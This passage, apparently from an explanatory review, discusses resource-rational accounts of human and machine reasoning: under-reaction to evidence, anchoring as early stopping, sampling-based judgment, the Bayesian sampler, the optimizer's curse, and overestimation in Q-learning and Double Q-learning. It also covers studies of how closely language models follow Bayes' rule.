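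The formula describes the errors but doesn't explain why people underweight the prior in some settings and the evidence in others. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that a network with limited capacity becomes most accurate on the problems it encounters most often, and learns to ignore whichever source of information usually matters less. For example, a very small program might be able to use either the prior or the evidence, but not both. If priors vary widely in its training problems and the evidence is usually weak, it does best by using the prior. Given an even prior and evidence that favours one hypothesis by 20 to 1, it will still answer 50%, although the correct answer is 95%. If it were trained on problems with strong evidence and similar priors, it would ignore the prior instead.

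Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in a new experiment and could control which source people under-used by changing the mix of problems. The theory also accounts for how earlier questions affect later answers, and for belief bias, in which people judge an argument partly by how plausible its conclusion is.

Older explanations fit some of these data poorly. The idea that subjects misjudge how variable random samples are does not explain why they also under-react to a single chip, when the experimenter has told them the proportions in each bag and there is nothing left to misjudge. A tendency to avoid extreme answers cannot explain why the size of the error changes between experiments with the same correct answer.

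Under-reaction to evidence may also be a way of saving effort. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites a meta-analysis of experiments like the one with poker chips, in which people gave the evidence clearly too little weight and the prior almost its full weight. It then derives this pattern from a trade-off. The agent wants beliefs q close to the true posterior but pays a cost λ for each unit of divergence from its prior, so it minimises

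$$KL(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}) + \lambda\,KL(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The solution is the formula above with α_P = 1 and α_L = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the robot's posterior after an alarm is again 3.1%. This posterior is the best trade-off between accurate beliefs and the penalty for changing them, but it leads to the wrong decision about the repair because the trade-off ignores the cost of a fault. The solution also depends on the assumption that larger changes of belief are penalised more, and it cannot by itself explain why people neglect the prior in cases like Jack's.

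### Approximation is also intractable

None of these methods gives a good approximation in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Even crude probability estimates would be enough to solve a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. A Bayesian network can represent the puzzle with one extra node that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. Suppose an agent learns that this node is true and can estimate the probability of "yes" for any variable with an error below 50 percentage points. It gives the first variable whichever value seems more likely, adds this to the evidence, and moves on to the next variable. An error below 50 points is never large enough to make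 an impossible value look more likely than a certain one, so the agent always finds a solution if there is one.

Cognitive scientists had often defended Bayesian models of the mind by saying that the brain only approximates the calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that the approximation is intractable too unless the problems are restricted in some way. The result also covers approximation by sampling. Brains may still approximate Bayes' rule, but anyone who says they do has to explain what makes the problems brains face easier than the general case.

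One such restriction is a network with few connections. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that even exact inference is tractable if each variable has few possible values and the network has a low treewidth. Treewidth measures how far the network is from a simple branching tree. With 50 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 3, an agent can work with about 50 small tables of at most 16 numbers each, instead of one table of 2^50 numbers. Less is known about which restrictions make approximation tractable when exact inference is not.

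Variational inference can return an answer quickly even on hard problems, but the closest distribution in the family it searches may be far from the posterior. A trained network is also fast, but its accuracy depends on how closely new problems resemble its training problems.

### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

The review *Everything Is Prediction* explains that training a language model to predict the next word is a form of learned inference. To predict well, the model has to infer the kind of text from the words so far. The review adds that real models only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency. For example, changing the order of the examples in a prompt changes the models' predictions.

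*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compares the updates models make with those implied by Bayes' theorem and the models' own probabilities. In one example, a speaker is about to name either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as a favourite author. The researchers measured the probability a model gave each name before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. They also measured how likely the model thought an admirer of each author was to make that remark. From these probabilities, they calculated how much the remark should have changed the odds.

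Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between actual and required updates ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the ten tabulated models, and larger models generally did better. But all the models updated too little. Plotting actual against required updates on a logarithmic scale should give a slope of 1, and the slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about three. This resembles human under-reaction, although random errors in the measured likelihoods may account for part of the flattening. The models were also small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and had been trained only to predict text.

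*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates about an opponent followed Bayes' rule less closely as evidence accumulated over long games. In early rounds, beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs the model stated.

A model that gathers its own evidence must also judge which question would be most informative. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, against an approximately Bayesian standard. The model asked the most informative question 30% of the time when identifying a hidden circuit, but only 0.2% of the time when working out someone's taste in films. In 38% of the film dialogues, it opened with the same pair of films.

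*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough for exact Bayesian updating. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers simulated 624 types of user and tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights after each round.

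Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. On a task where random choice is right 33% of the time, the best of eight language models reached only 58% after five rounds, and most hardly improved after the first. Extending the task to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement. Exact Bayesian updating was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, while human participants improved from 39% to 47%.

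Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned from dialogues in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the recommendations of the exact Bayesian program, which are often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Trained on correct answers (%) | Trained on Bayesian guesses (%) |
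|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian program's wrong guesses were more useful for training than the correct answers, probably because the program bases its guesses on the evidence available at the time, so a model can learn how the evidence leads to the guess. After one round, the correct answer often depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed. Training on the guesses also improved performance on other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels, which it had not practised, rose from 37% to 66%, compared with 53% after training on correct answers.

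Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what this training changes inside Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the exact program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers, and reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions. By feeding these estimates into an explicit expected-utility calculation, they found that the Bayesian version already chose about as well as its estimates allowed. The other version's estimates were less accurate, and it also failed to use some of the information in them when choosing.

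The exact Bayesian program lost its advantage over the models trained to imitate it when the users were real people. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and many chose flights that did not match their stated preferences. The program assumes that users always choose according to fixed preferences, so a single careless choice can lead it to rule out the correct preferences. The models had learned only an approximation of the program's method, and they predicted people's choices better than it did.

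## Judging from a few samples and stopping early

An agent that cannot work with its whole posterior can draw samples from it instead. Each sample is one way the world might be, and more likely possibilities come up more often. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) shows that when sampling takes time, a good decision often needs only one sample.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to choose between two aisles. Exactly one is clear, and the posterior probability that it is the left one is 0.7. An exact agent always goes left and is right 70% of the time. A robot that acts on a single sample goes left in 70% of cases and right in 30%, so its chance of choosing correctly is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If it draws several samples and follows the majority, its accuracy is

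$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

where p is the probability of the likelier option and q is the chance that most of the samples favour that option. With three samples q is 0.784 and the accuracy is 61.4%. With five samples the figures are 0.837 and 63.5%.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of the probability. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 to be "morally certain" of a probability to within a small margin. But the robot only needs to know which aisle is more likely to be clear, and a rough estimate is usually enough.

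### When another sample is not worth its time

Suppose each sample takes one second, and the robot earns a point for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. The table shows how many points it earns in 1,000 seconds, depending on how long it takes to cross an aisle.

| Samples per choice | Accuracy (%) | Points if crossing takes 5 s | Points if crossing takes 20 s | Points if crossing takes 60 s |
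|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 58 | 96.7 | 27.6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 76.7 | 26.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 68 | 34.0 | 19.4 | 9.1 |

If crossing is quick, the robot earns the most points by guessing at random and making as many trips as possible. When crossing takes 20 seconds, one sample is best, and when it takes 60 seconds, five are best. Fifteen samples give the most accurate choices in the table but never earn the most points.

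The robot doesn't normally know in advance how hard a choice will be, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. One sample then raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, three raise it to 70%, and an exact agent reaches only 75%. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues speculate that ratios near ten are realistic for psychology experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds.

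Extra samples help most when p is around 0.7. Near 0.5 there is almost nothing to learn, and near 1 the first sample already gives the right answer. Extra samples are also more useful when there are more options. The best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. People's response times grow the same way, which psychologists call the Hick–Hyman law.

### Evidence that people sample

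In an experiment by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, along with similar everyday quantities. The median answers were close to the best Bayesian predictions. But individual answers varied about as much as the posterior, as if each person had imagined one or two cakes and reported their baking time. These errors are noise, so averaging over many people removes most of them.

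Michael Mozer and colleagues replied that each person may remember very few cakes. In that case nobody has the full posterior, and the accurate median comes from pooling many people's limited knowledge. The two explanations differ on what happens when the same person guesses twice. Someone with fixed, limited knowledge should keep making the same error, but one person's two guesses become less alike the further apart they are made. Vul and colleagues take this as evidence that people draw new samples from a wider range of knowledge.

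In a typical probability matching experiment, a light comes on at the left in 70% of trials, and many people predict "left" about 70% of the time, although always predicting "left" would be right more often. An agent that acts on one sample behaves the same way. The sampling account predicts that probability matching should fade as the stakes rise, because extra samples become worth the time they take. A list of biases doesn't provide that prediction. Across 25 studies, the correlation between the money at stake and the estimated number of samples was 0.61, but the studies also differed in other ways, and the estimates assume that people were sampling in the first place.

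An agent can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. This rule is sensible and needs about as many samples on average, but it can lead some people to hold extreme opinions on very little evidence. Someone whose first piece of evidence happens to be strong has no reason to look further, while someone who starts with weak evidence keeps going and sees a more balanced selection. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* (2022) reanalysed seven studies in which people gathered information piece by piece, and found that they based their decisions on information more extreme than what their environment offered.

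### Anchoring as early stopping

Vul and colleagues assume that each sample comes straight from the posterior. In a complicated problem, even one such sample can take a lot of computation. Programs usually start from an initial value and improve it gradually, so if they stop too soon, the result is still close to that value. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that this explains anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered.

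In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, although the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they are given, called the anchor, and adjust their estimate too little.

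The 2012 model uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method. At each step, the agent considers a small random change to its current estimate. If the new value is more probable, the agent accepts it. If the new value is, say, half as probable as the old one, the agent accepts it half the time. After enough steps, the estimate is a sample from the posterior and no longer depends on the anchor. The early steps remove most of the error, so the agent may do better to stop while the anchor still has some influence.

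A simplified version shows where to stop. Suppose the estimate starts at a distance g₀ from the right answer, each step multiplies the remaining gap by ρ (a number below 1), and each step costs c. If the agent pays one unit for each unit of error, its total cost after t steps is

$$g_0\,\rho^{t} + c\,t$$

Further steps are worthwhile as long as they reduce the gap by more than they cost. The best stopping point leaves a gap of

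$$\frac{c}{-\ln\rho}$$

With an initial gap of 100, ρ = 0.9 and c = 1, the agent stops after about 22 steps with a gap of about 9.5. If the right answer is 100, an agent that starts from 0 stops at about 90.5, and one that starts from 200 stops at about 109.5. The total cost is about 32, and reducing the gap to 1 would take about 44 steps and raise it to about 45.

This error is a bias because it is always on the anchor's side. It is still worth accepting, because each further step would add a larger penalty than it removed. If the penalty per step doubled, the agent should stop after about 16 steps, with a gap of 19. It should take about 29 steps, leaving a gap of 4.7, if the penalty for error doubled instead.

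The simplified model assumes that the agent knows the size of the gap and the direction of the answer, but an agent that knew both could go straight to the answer. A real agent must choose the number of steps without this information, for instance by taking the number that works best for typical questions. If it always takes 22 steps, about 10% of any initial gap remains, so the bias is proportional to the distance between the anchor and the truth.

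Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker had found something like this in 1989. They took the last three digits of students' telephone numbers, added 400, and asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year. The students' estimates of the date rose roughly linearly with this anchor year.

The model also does not explain why an agent doesn't correct an error it can predict. If the agent's steps always closed 90% of the gap, it could divide the total adjustment by 0.9 and get the right answer with almost no extra computation. In practice this correction would be unreliable, because individual estimates are noisy and progress is faster on some questions than on others. Still, the model compares only stopping points, so it does not show that stopping early is better than every other use of the same time.

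### Changing the cost of time and error

If anchoring comes from stopping early, it should increase when people are penalised for taking time and decrease when they are penalised for errors. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw a timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, and had to predict when the passenger would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

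The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and gave them no anchor. The second had 43 and asked them before each prediction whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, set at three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. The table shows how far participants moved from their estimated starting point towards the actual departure time, as a percentage of the distance.

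| Cost of time | Cost of errors | No anchor given (%) | Anchor given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| None | High | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| High | None | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| High | High | 42.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted least when they were charged only for time and most when they were charged only for errors. Charging for time reduced adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% in the first experiment and from 37.2% to 28.2% in the second, averaged across the conditions with and without a charge for errors. Averaged across the conditions with and without a charge for time, charging for errors raised adjustment from 31.6% to 50.1% in the first experiment. For the second, the article's text gives an increase from 31.2% to 34.2%, but the averages in its table imply an increase from about 27% to 38%.

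The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages. Nobody could know exactly when a bus would leave, so even an ideal forecaster would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, and would therefore also seem to adjust too little by this measure. When errors carried no penalty, participants had no reason to answer carefully, so some of the effect may reflect careless clicking rather than smaller adjustments from an anchor.

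The anchors in the second experiment also had a surprisingly small effect. In one scenario the two buses ran 20 minutes apart, so the anchors were also 20 minutes apart. If people had started from the anchors and moved about 30% of the way toward the same value, their predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. Across the experiment, predictions averaged 12.1 minutes with the high anchor and 10.0 with the low one. Most participants therefore probably started from a value of their own and gave the anchor only some weight.

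Lieder and colleagues used only two levels for each cost. They point out that their results can't distinguish a gradual trade-off from a switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

### Anchoring without adjustment

Some explanations of anchoring involve no adjustment. According to Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone who has just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will think of long rivers, and these memories influence the estimate. In one of their experiments, the anchor had an effect only when its meaning was related to the question. This result fits their theory better than one in which people simply search from whatever number is at hand.

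People may also treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, somebody who asks whether a bridge is longer than 300 metres probably thinks 300 is a plausible length. Moving towards that number is then a normal use of evidence, not a shortcut. This explanation works less well when the anchor comes from a telephone number or a wheel of fortune, although people might still assume that an experimenter wouldn't ask a question with an obvious answer.

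Paying people for accuracy usually failed to reduce the effect of an anchor supplied by the experimenter, and for a long time this seemed to be evidence against adjustment. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves, such as 100°C when estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Mental effort affects how far people adjust from these anchors. People who had to remember an eight-letter string while answering covered 72% of the distance to the right answer, compared with 101% for people who didn't.

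Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that rewards also make people adjust further from supplied anchors, provided they know whether the right answer is higher or lower. The early-stopping model can explain this, because a person who doesn't know the direction will take many of the extra steps the wrong way. Rewards also mattered with supplied anchors in the bus experiments. So people probably adjust to some extent from both kinds of anchor, though memory and hints may also contribute.

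Spicer and colleagues at the University of Warwick reported in 2022 that perceptual and cognitive judgments sometimes move away from the comparison value, an effect called repulsion, as well as toward it, as in anchoring. On average, stopping early can only bias estimates toward the anchor, so repulsion needs another explanation.

### Imagining the extreme outcomes first

Deciding from a few samples is dangerous when one unlikely outcome matters far more than the rest. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which a single sample misses the bullet five times out of six. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that an agent would need 51 samples to refuse the game 99.99% of the time. It would need almost 700,000 samples to have a 50% chance of considering a disaster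 with a probability of one in a million.

Their solution is to draw outcomes according to importance as well as probability. When an agent compares two options, it imagines outcome o with a probability proportional to

$$p(o)\,\lvert \Delta u(o)\rvert$$

where Δu(o) is the difference in utility between the options if o happens. An agent that samples in this way almost always thinks of the bullet first, so one sample is enough to refuse the game.

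The warehouse robot from the first section shows why weighted sampling helps. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 9.2%. Repairing is better than carrying on by 140 if there is a fault and worse by 10 if there is none, so the ideal agent repairs. A robot that draws one ordinary sample draws a fault, and so repairs, only 9.2% of the time. With weighted sampling, a fault has a weight of 0.092 × 140 = 12.9 and no fault has a weight of 0.908 × 10 = 9.1, so the robot repairs 59% of the time. To repair that often with ordinary sampling, it would have to average the outcomes of about nine samples.

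The robot can then choose whichever option did better in more of the scenarios it imagined. It will imagine a fault more than half the time if and only if repairing has the higher expected utility, so with enough samples the majority will be right. But if it used the same scenarios to estimate how common faults are, it would put the probability at around 59% instead of 9.2%. It could correct for the weighting, but with only a few samples some error would remain. A procedure that improves decisions can therefore make beliefs less accurate.

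The agent would save no effort if it had to evaluate every outcome before deciding which to imagine. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu suggest that it can rely on memory instead, because experiences leave stronger traces, and so come to mind more easily, the further their utility is from what the person usually experiences. A gambler may therefore recall one win of $1,000 about as readily as more than a thousand losses of $1.

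People are known to overestimate the frequency of events that come to mind easily. According to the sampling account, the overestimate should also grow with the event's stakes. To test this, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. Among the 78 participants who remained after exclusions, the rank correlation between average extremity ratings and average relative overestimates was 0.46, but the correlation across individual answers was only 0.14. Participants overestimated murders by a factor of about 159 and slightly underestimated headaches.

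The most extreme events in such a list also tend to be rare, and people may overestimate rare events regardless of how extreme they seem, so the study alone can't separate the two effects. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) avoids this problem by having people learn by trial and error about gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People usually avoid risk when a described gamble offers gains and seek it when the gamble involves losses, but here they did the opposite. This makes sense if the largest gain and the largest loss carry too much weight in memory.

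Rare events can also have too little influence, because small samples often miss them. An outcome with a probability of 5% is absent from 77% of samples of five. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) varied the rarity and extremity of outcomes separately in choices people learned about from experience. The two effects were additive, but rarity mattered considerably more. People behaved as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, and extremity weakened this tendency without removing it. So people who have learned about a risk from experience do not necessarily give much weight to a rare disaster.

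People may also collect an unrepresentative sample. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), participants who could choose what to look at examined the rare outcomes of lopsided distributions too often, so the averages they saw were wrong. Participants who drew 20 samples made smaller errors than those who drew 10.

### The Bayesian sampler

Probability judgments based on a few samples have a different problem. If an agent imagines five shifts and none of them includes a fault, the observed frequency is zero, but it would be foolish to conclude that faults are impossible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this with a general-purpose prior that pulls every estimate towards 50%. If the event occurs in S out of N samples, the estimate is

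$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the prior. With N = 5 and β = 1, the lowest possible estimate is 1/7, or 14%, and the highest is 86%.

The correction makes estimates more accurate on average but biases them toward 50%. If all probabilities are equally common, the root-mean-square error of a five-sample estimate falls from 18 percentage points to 15. However, an event with a true probability of 95% gets an average estimate of 82%, and one with a probability of 1% gets 15%. The prior therefore does badly on questions about rare events, even though it helps across all kinds of questions. Using it would be a serious mistake for the robot deciding whether to repair before any alarm has sounded, because every possible estimate is above the 6.7% threshold and the robot would repair on every shift.

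Although it improves accuracy, it also makes the estimates incoherent. Suppose exactly one of a robot's four motors is faulty, and each is equally likely to be faulty. The average estimate for each motor is about 32%, so the four add up to 129% rather than 100%.

The model also predicts which rules of probability people will break and which they will seem to follow. The estimates for "this motor is faulty" and "this motor is fine" should still add up to 100% on average, because the two biases cancel. They cancel in a longer formula too. By the laws of probability,

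$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

If an agent uses the same number of samples for all four estimates, the prior adds the same amount to each, and these amounts cancel because the equation adds two of the estimates and subtracts the other two. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts found in 2014 that people's judgments came close to satisfying this equation on average, although the same people violated other rules. We would have no reason to expect this result from a list of biases.

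People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Explaining this error in average judgments requires a further assumption, that people draw fewer samples for the combination and so rely more on the prior. They may do this because two events are harder to imagine together. Suppose A has a probability of 10% and "A and B" has a probability of 8%. With five samples for A and three for the combination, the average estimates are 21% and 25%, so the less likely event seems more likely. With equal sample sizes, chance could still reverse the order in individual judgments but not on average.

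Costello and Watts explained these patterns differently. In their model, people have no prior but sometimes misread a memory, counting a shift with a fault as one without or the other way round. If this happens with probability d, the average estimate of an event with true probability P is

$$(1-2d)\,P + d$$

With d = 1/7, this is exactly the average that the Bayesian sampler gives for N = 5 and β = 1. The same bias could therefore come from a sensible correction or from a faulty memory, and we can't tell which from average judgments about single events.

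The models do differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a fault given that an alarm has sounded. In Costello and Watts's model, a misreading can also affect which shifts count as having an alarm. In the Bayesian sampler, the agent imagines only shifts with an alarm and then applies its usual correction. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two experiments, and the Bayesian sampler fitted the average judgments better. For the spread of individual answers, the better-fitting model depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people had drawn.

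*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to numerical estimates, choices, confidence and response times. In this version, each sample tends to resemble the one before it, as in the early-stopping model of anchoring. Response times make the theory easier to test, because a person who takes longer should have drawn more samples, which should reduce the pull towards 50%.

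## Picking the option with the highest estimated value

Noise averages out over many estimates, but not if the agent uses only the highest one. An option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. The estimate for the chosen option is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

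Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

The excess shrinks when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. Because of a faulty simulation, they had understated the disappointment for a gap of 1 as 0.22.

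| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Best option chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. Expecting too much does no harm if the agent has to take one of the three. But if it can also choose an option whose value it already knows, such as doing nothing, overestimating the winner can lead it to make a much worse choice.

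*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines this problem in systems where a language model proposes changes and keeps those that do better in a test. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of e. The change passes only if the noise exceeds e, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, the test overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half of e.

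### Shrinking the estimates

The curse comes from a shortcut, which is to treat the estimates as if they were the true values. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. But when the agent chooses, it knows the estimates and not the true values, so it needs the average true value of options with estimates like these. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to compute this with Bayes' rule. If the true values and the noise both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate for option i is

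$$m_i + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m_i)$$

where V_i is the original estimate, σ_i the standard deviation of its noise, m_i the prior average for options of this kind, and τ the standard deviation of true values around that average. The robot that kept a quarter of the observed difference between two aisles was applying the same formula.

The correction always lowers an estimate above its prior average, but often leaves the choice unchanged. In the table, τ is 10, and the estimates are 70 for option A and 64 for option B.

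| Situation | Noise in A, B | Prior average for A, B | Corrected A | Corrected B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reliability and priors | 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 60 | 57 | A |
| B measured more reliably | 10, 5 | 50, 50 | 60 | 61.2 | B |
| A from a weaker group | 10, 10 | 40, 50 | 55 | 57 | B |

When reliability and priors are equal, the formula moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the same point, so their order can't change. The agent makes the same choice with or without the correction, but the correction gives it a better idea of the value it will get.

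The estimates themselves sometimes provide a prior, which addresses the common objection that nobody knows which one to use. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, invented an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. On each of the other nine, the label is the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, though each of the nine boxes held 45 coins.

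The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone produce 66.5, so nearly all the variation is noise. An agent should therefore keep only about 7% of each label's distance from the average of 48.6. That reduces the 60 to 49.4, just below the exact 50, so the agent correctly takes the box labelled 50. The margin is narrow, and nine labels give only a rough idea of the spread. With a bad prior, the corrected estimates can still be too high or too low.

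### How the error grows in Q-learning

In a single decision, the curse inflates one forecast. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, inflated forecasts become the data for later ones. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it can get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves its old estimate towards

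$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum picks out whichever action in s′ has the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one with a positive error. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for n equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. Each update then overestimates the value by an average of

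$$c = \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.06. But the estimates for s′ already include the overestimates from the states after it. If all the actions remain equally good and the noise continues, the total overestimate settles at c/(1 − γ), which is 0.6. With γ = 0.99 it is 6.6, or 66 times the largest error in any single estimate.

Overestimates can change how the program ranks actions, because their size depends on how many similar actions each state offers and how far the state is from the goal. A uniform overestimate would do no harm, since the program only compares actions. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates must be for a program to learn a path of a given length. If reaching the goal is worth 1, errors must stay below about 0.009 for a path of 60 steps with five actions available at each. They expected less trouble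 in games, where usually only a few moves are good, than in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful.

In one set of experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best learning method, the robot failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1. A lower discount factor, which shortens the agent's horizon, can thus protect it from inflated estimates as well as from an inaccurate model.

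### Double Q-learning

The program can avoid this inflation by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the method that van Hasselt proposed in *Double Q-learning* in 2010, the program keeps two tables, A and B, and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses an action, for instance by averaging the two tables, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It picks one of the tables at random to update, say A.
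3. It finds the action a* that has the highest value in s′ according to A.
4. It looks up the value of a* in B, and moves A's old estimate towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

When it picks B in step 2, the tables swap roles. The two tables learn from different experiences, so a chance error that makes a* look best in A is no more likely than any other error to appear in B.

This method can instead underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and each table's estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two estimates from one table averages 1.20, which is above the best action's true value of 1. Table A identifies the better action 76% of the time, so B's value for A's choice averages 0.76. This is the correct average value of the action A selects, but it is below the value of the best action. Van Hasselt proved that the double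 estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever A might select an inferior action.

Van Hasselt first tested Double Q-learning on roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing, which neither wins nor loses money. After 100,000 trials of every action, ordinary Q-learning estimated the value of each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning rate reduced the estimates to just under $10. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

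In a small grid world with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step, double Q-learning also earned much more than ordinary Q-learning. Yet its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate after 10,000 steps. Its decisions improved because the remaining errors distorted the comparison between actions less.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) applied the idea to DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image. DQN overestimated its future score in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its score fell as the overestimates grew. Double DQN changed only how the program computed its learning targets. It used the current network to choose the next action and an older copy of that network to estimate that action's value.

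On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. Results varied widely between games. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. DQN had already played Pong almost perfectly despite overestimating its score, so overestimation does not always lead to poor choices.

An older copy of a network shares many of its errors, so some overestimation remained. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two separate sets of values, as in the original method. Their program overestimated less than Double DQN and outscored it in 47 of 57 Atari games.

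### Choosing the best of many answers

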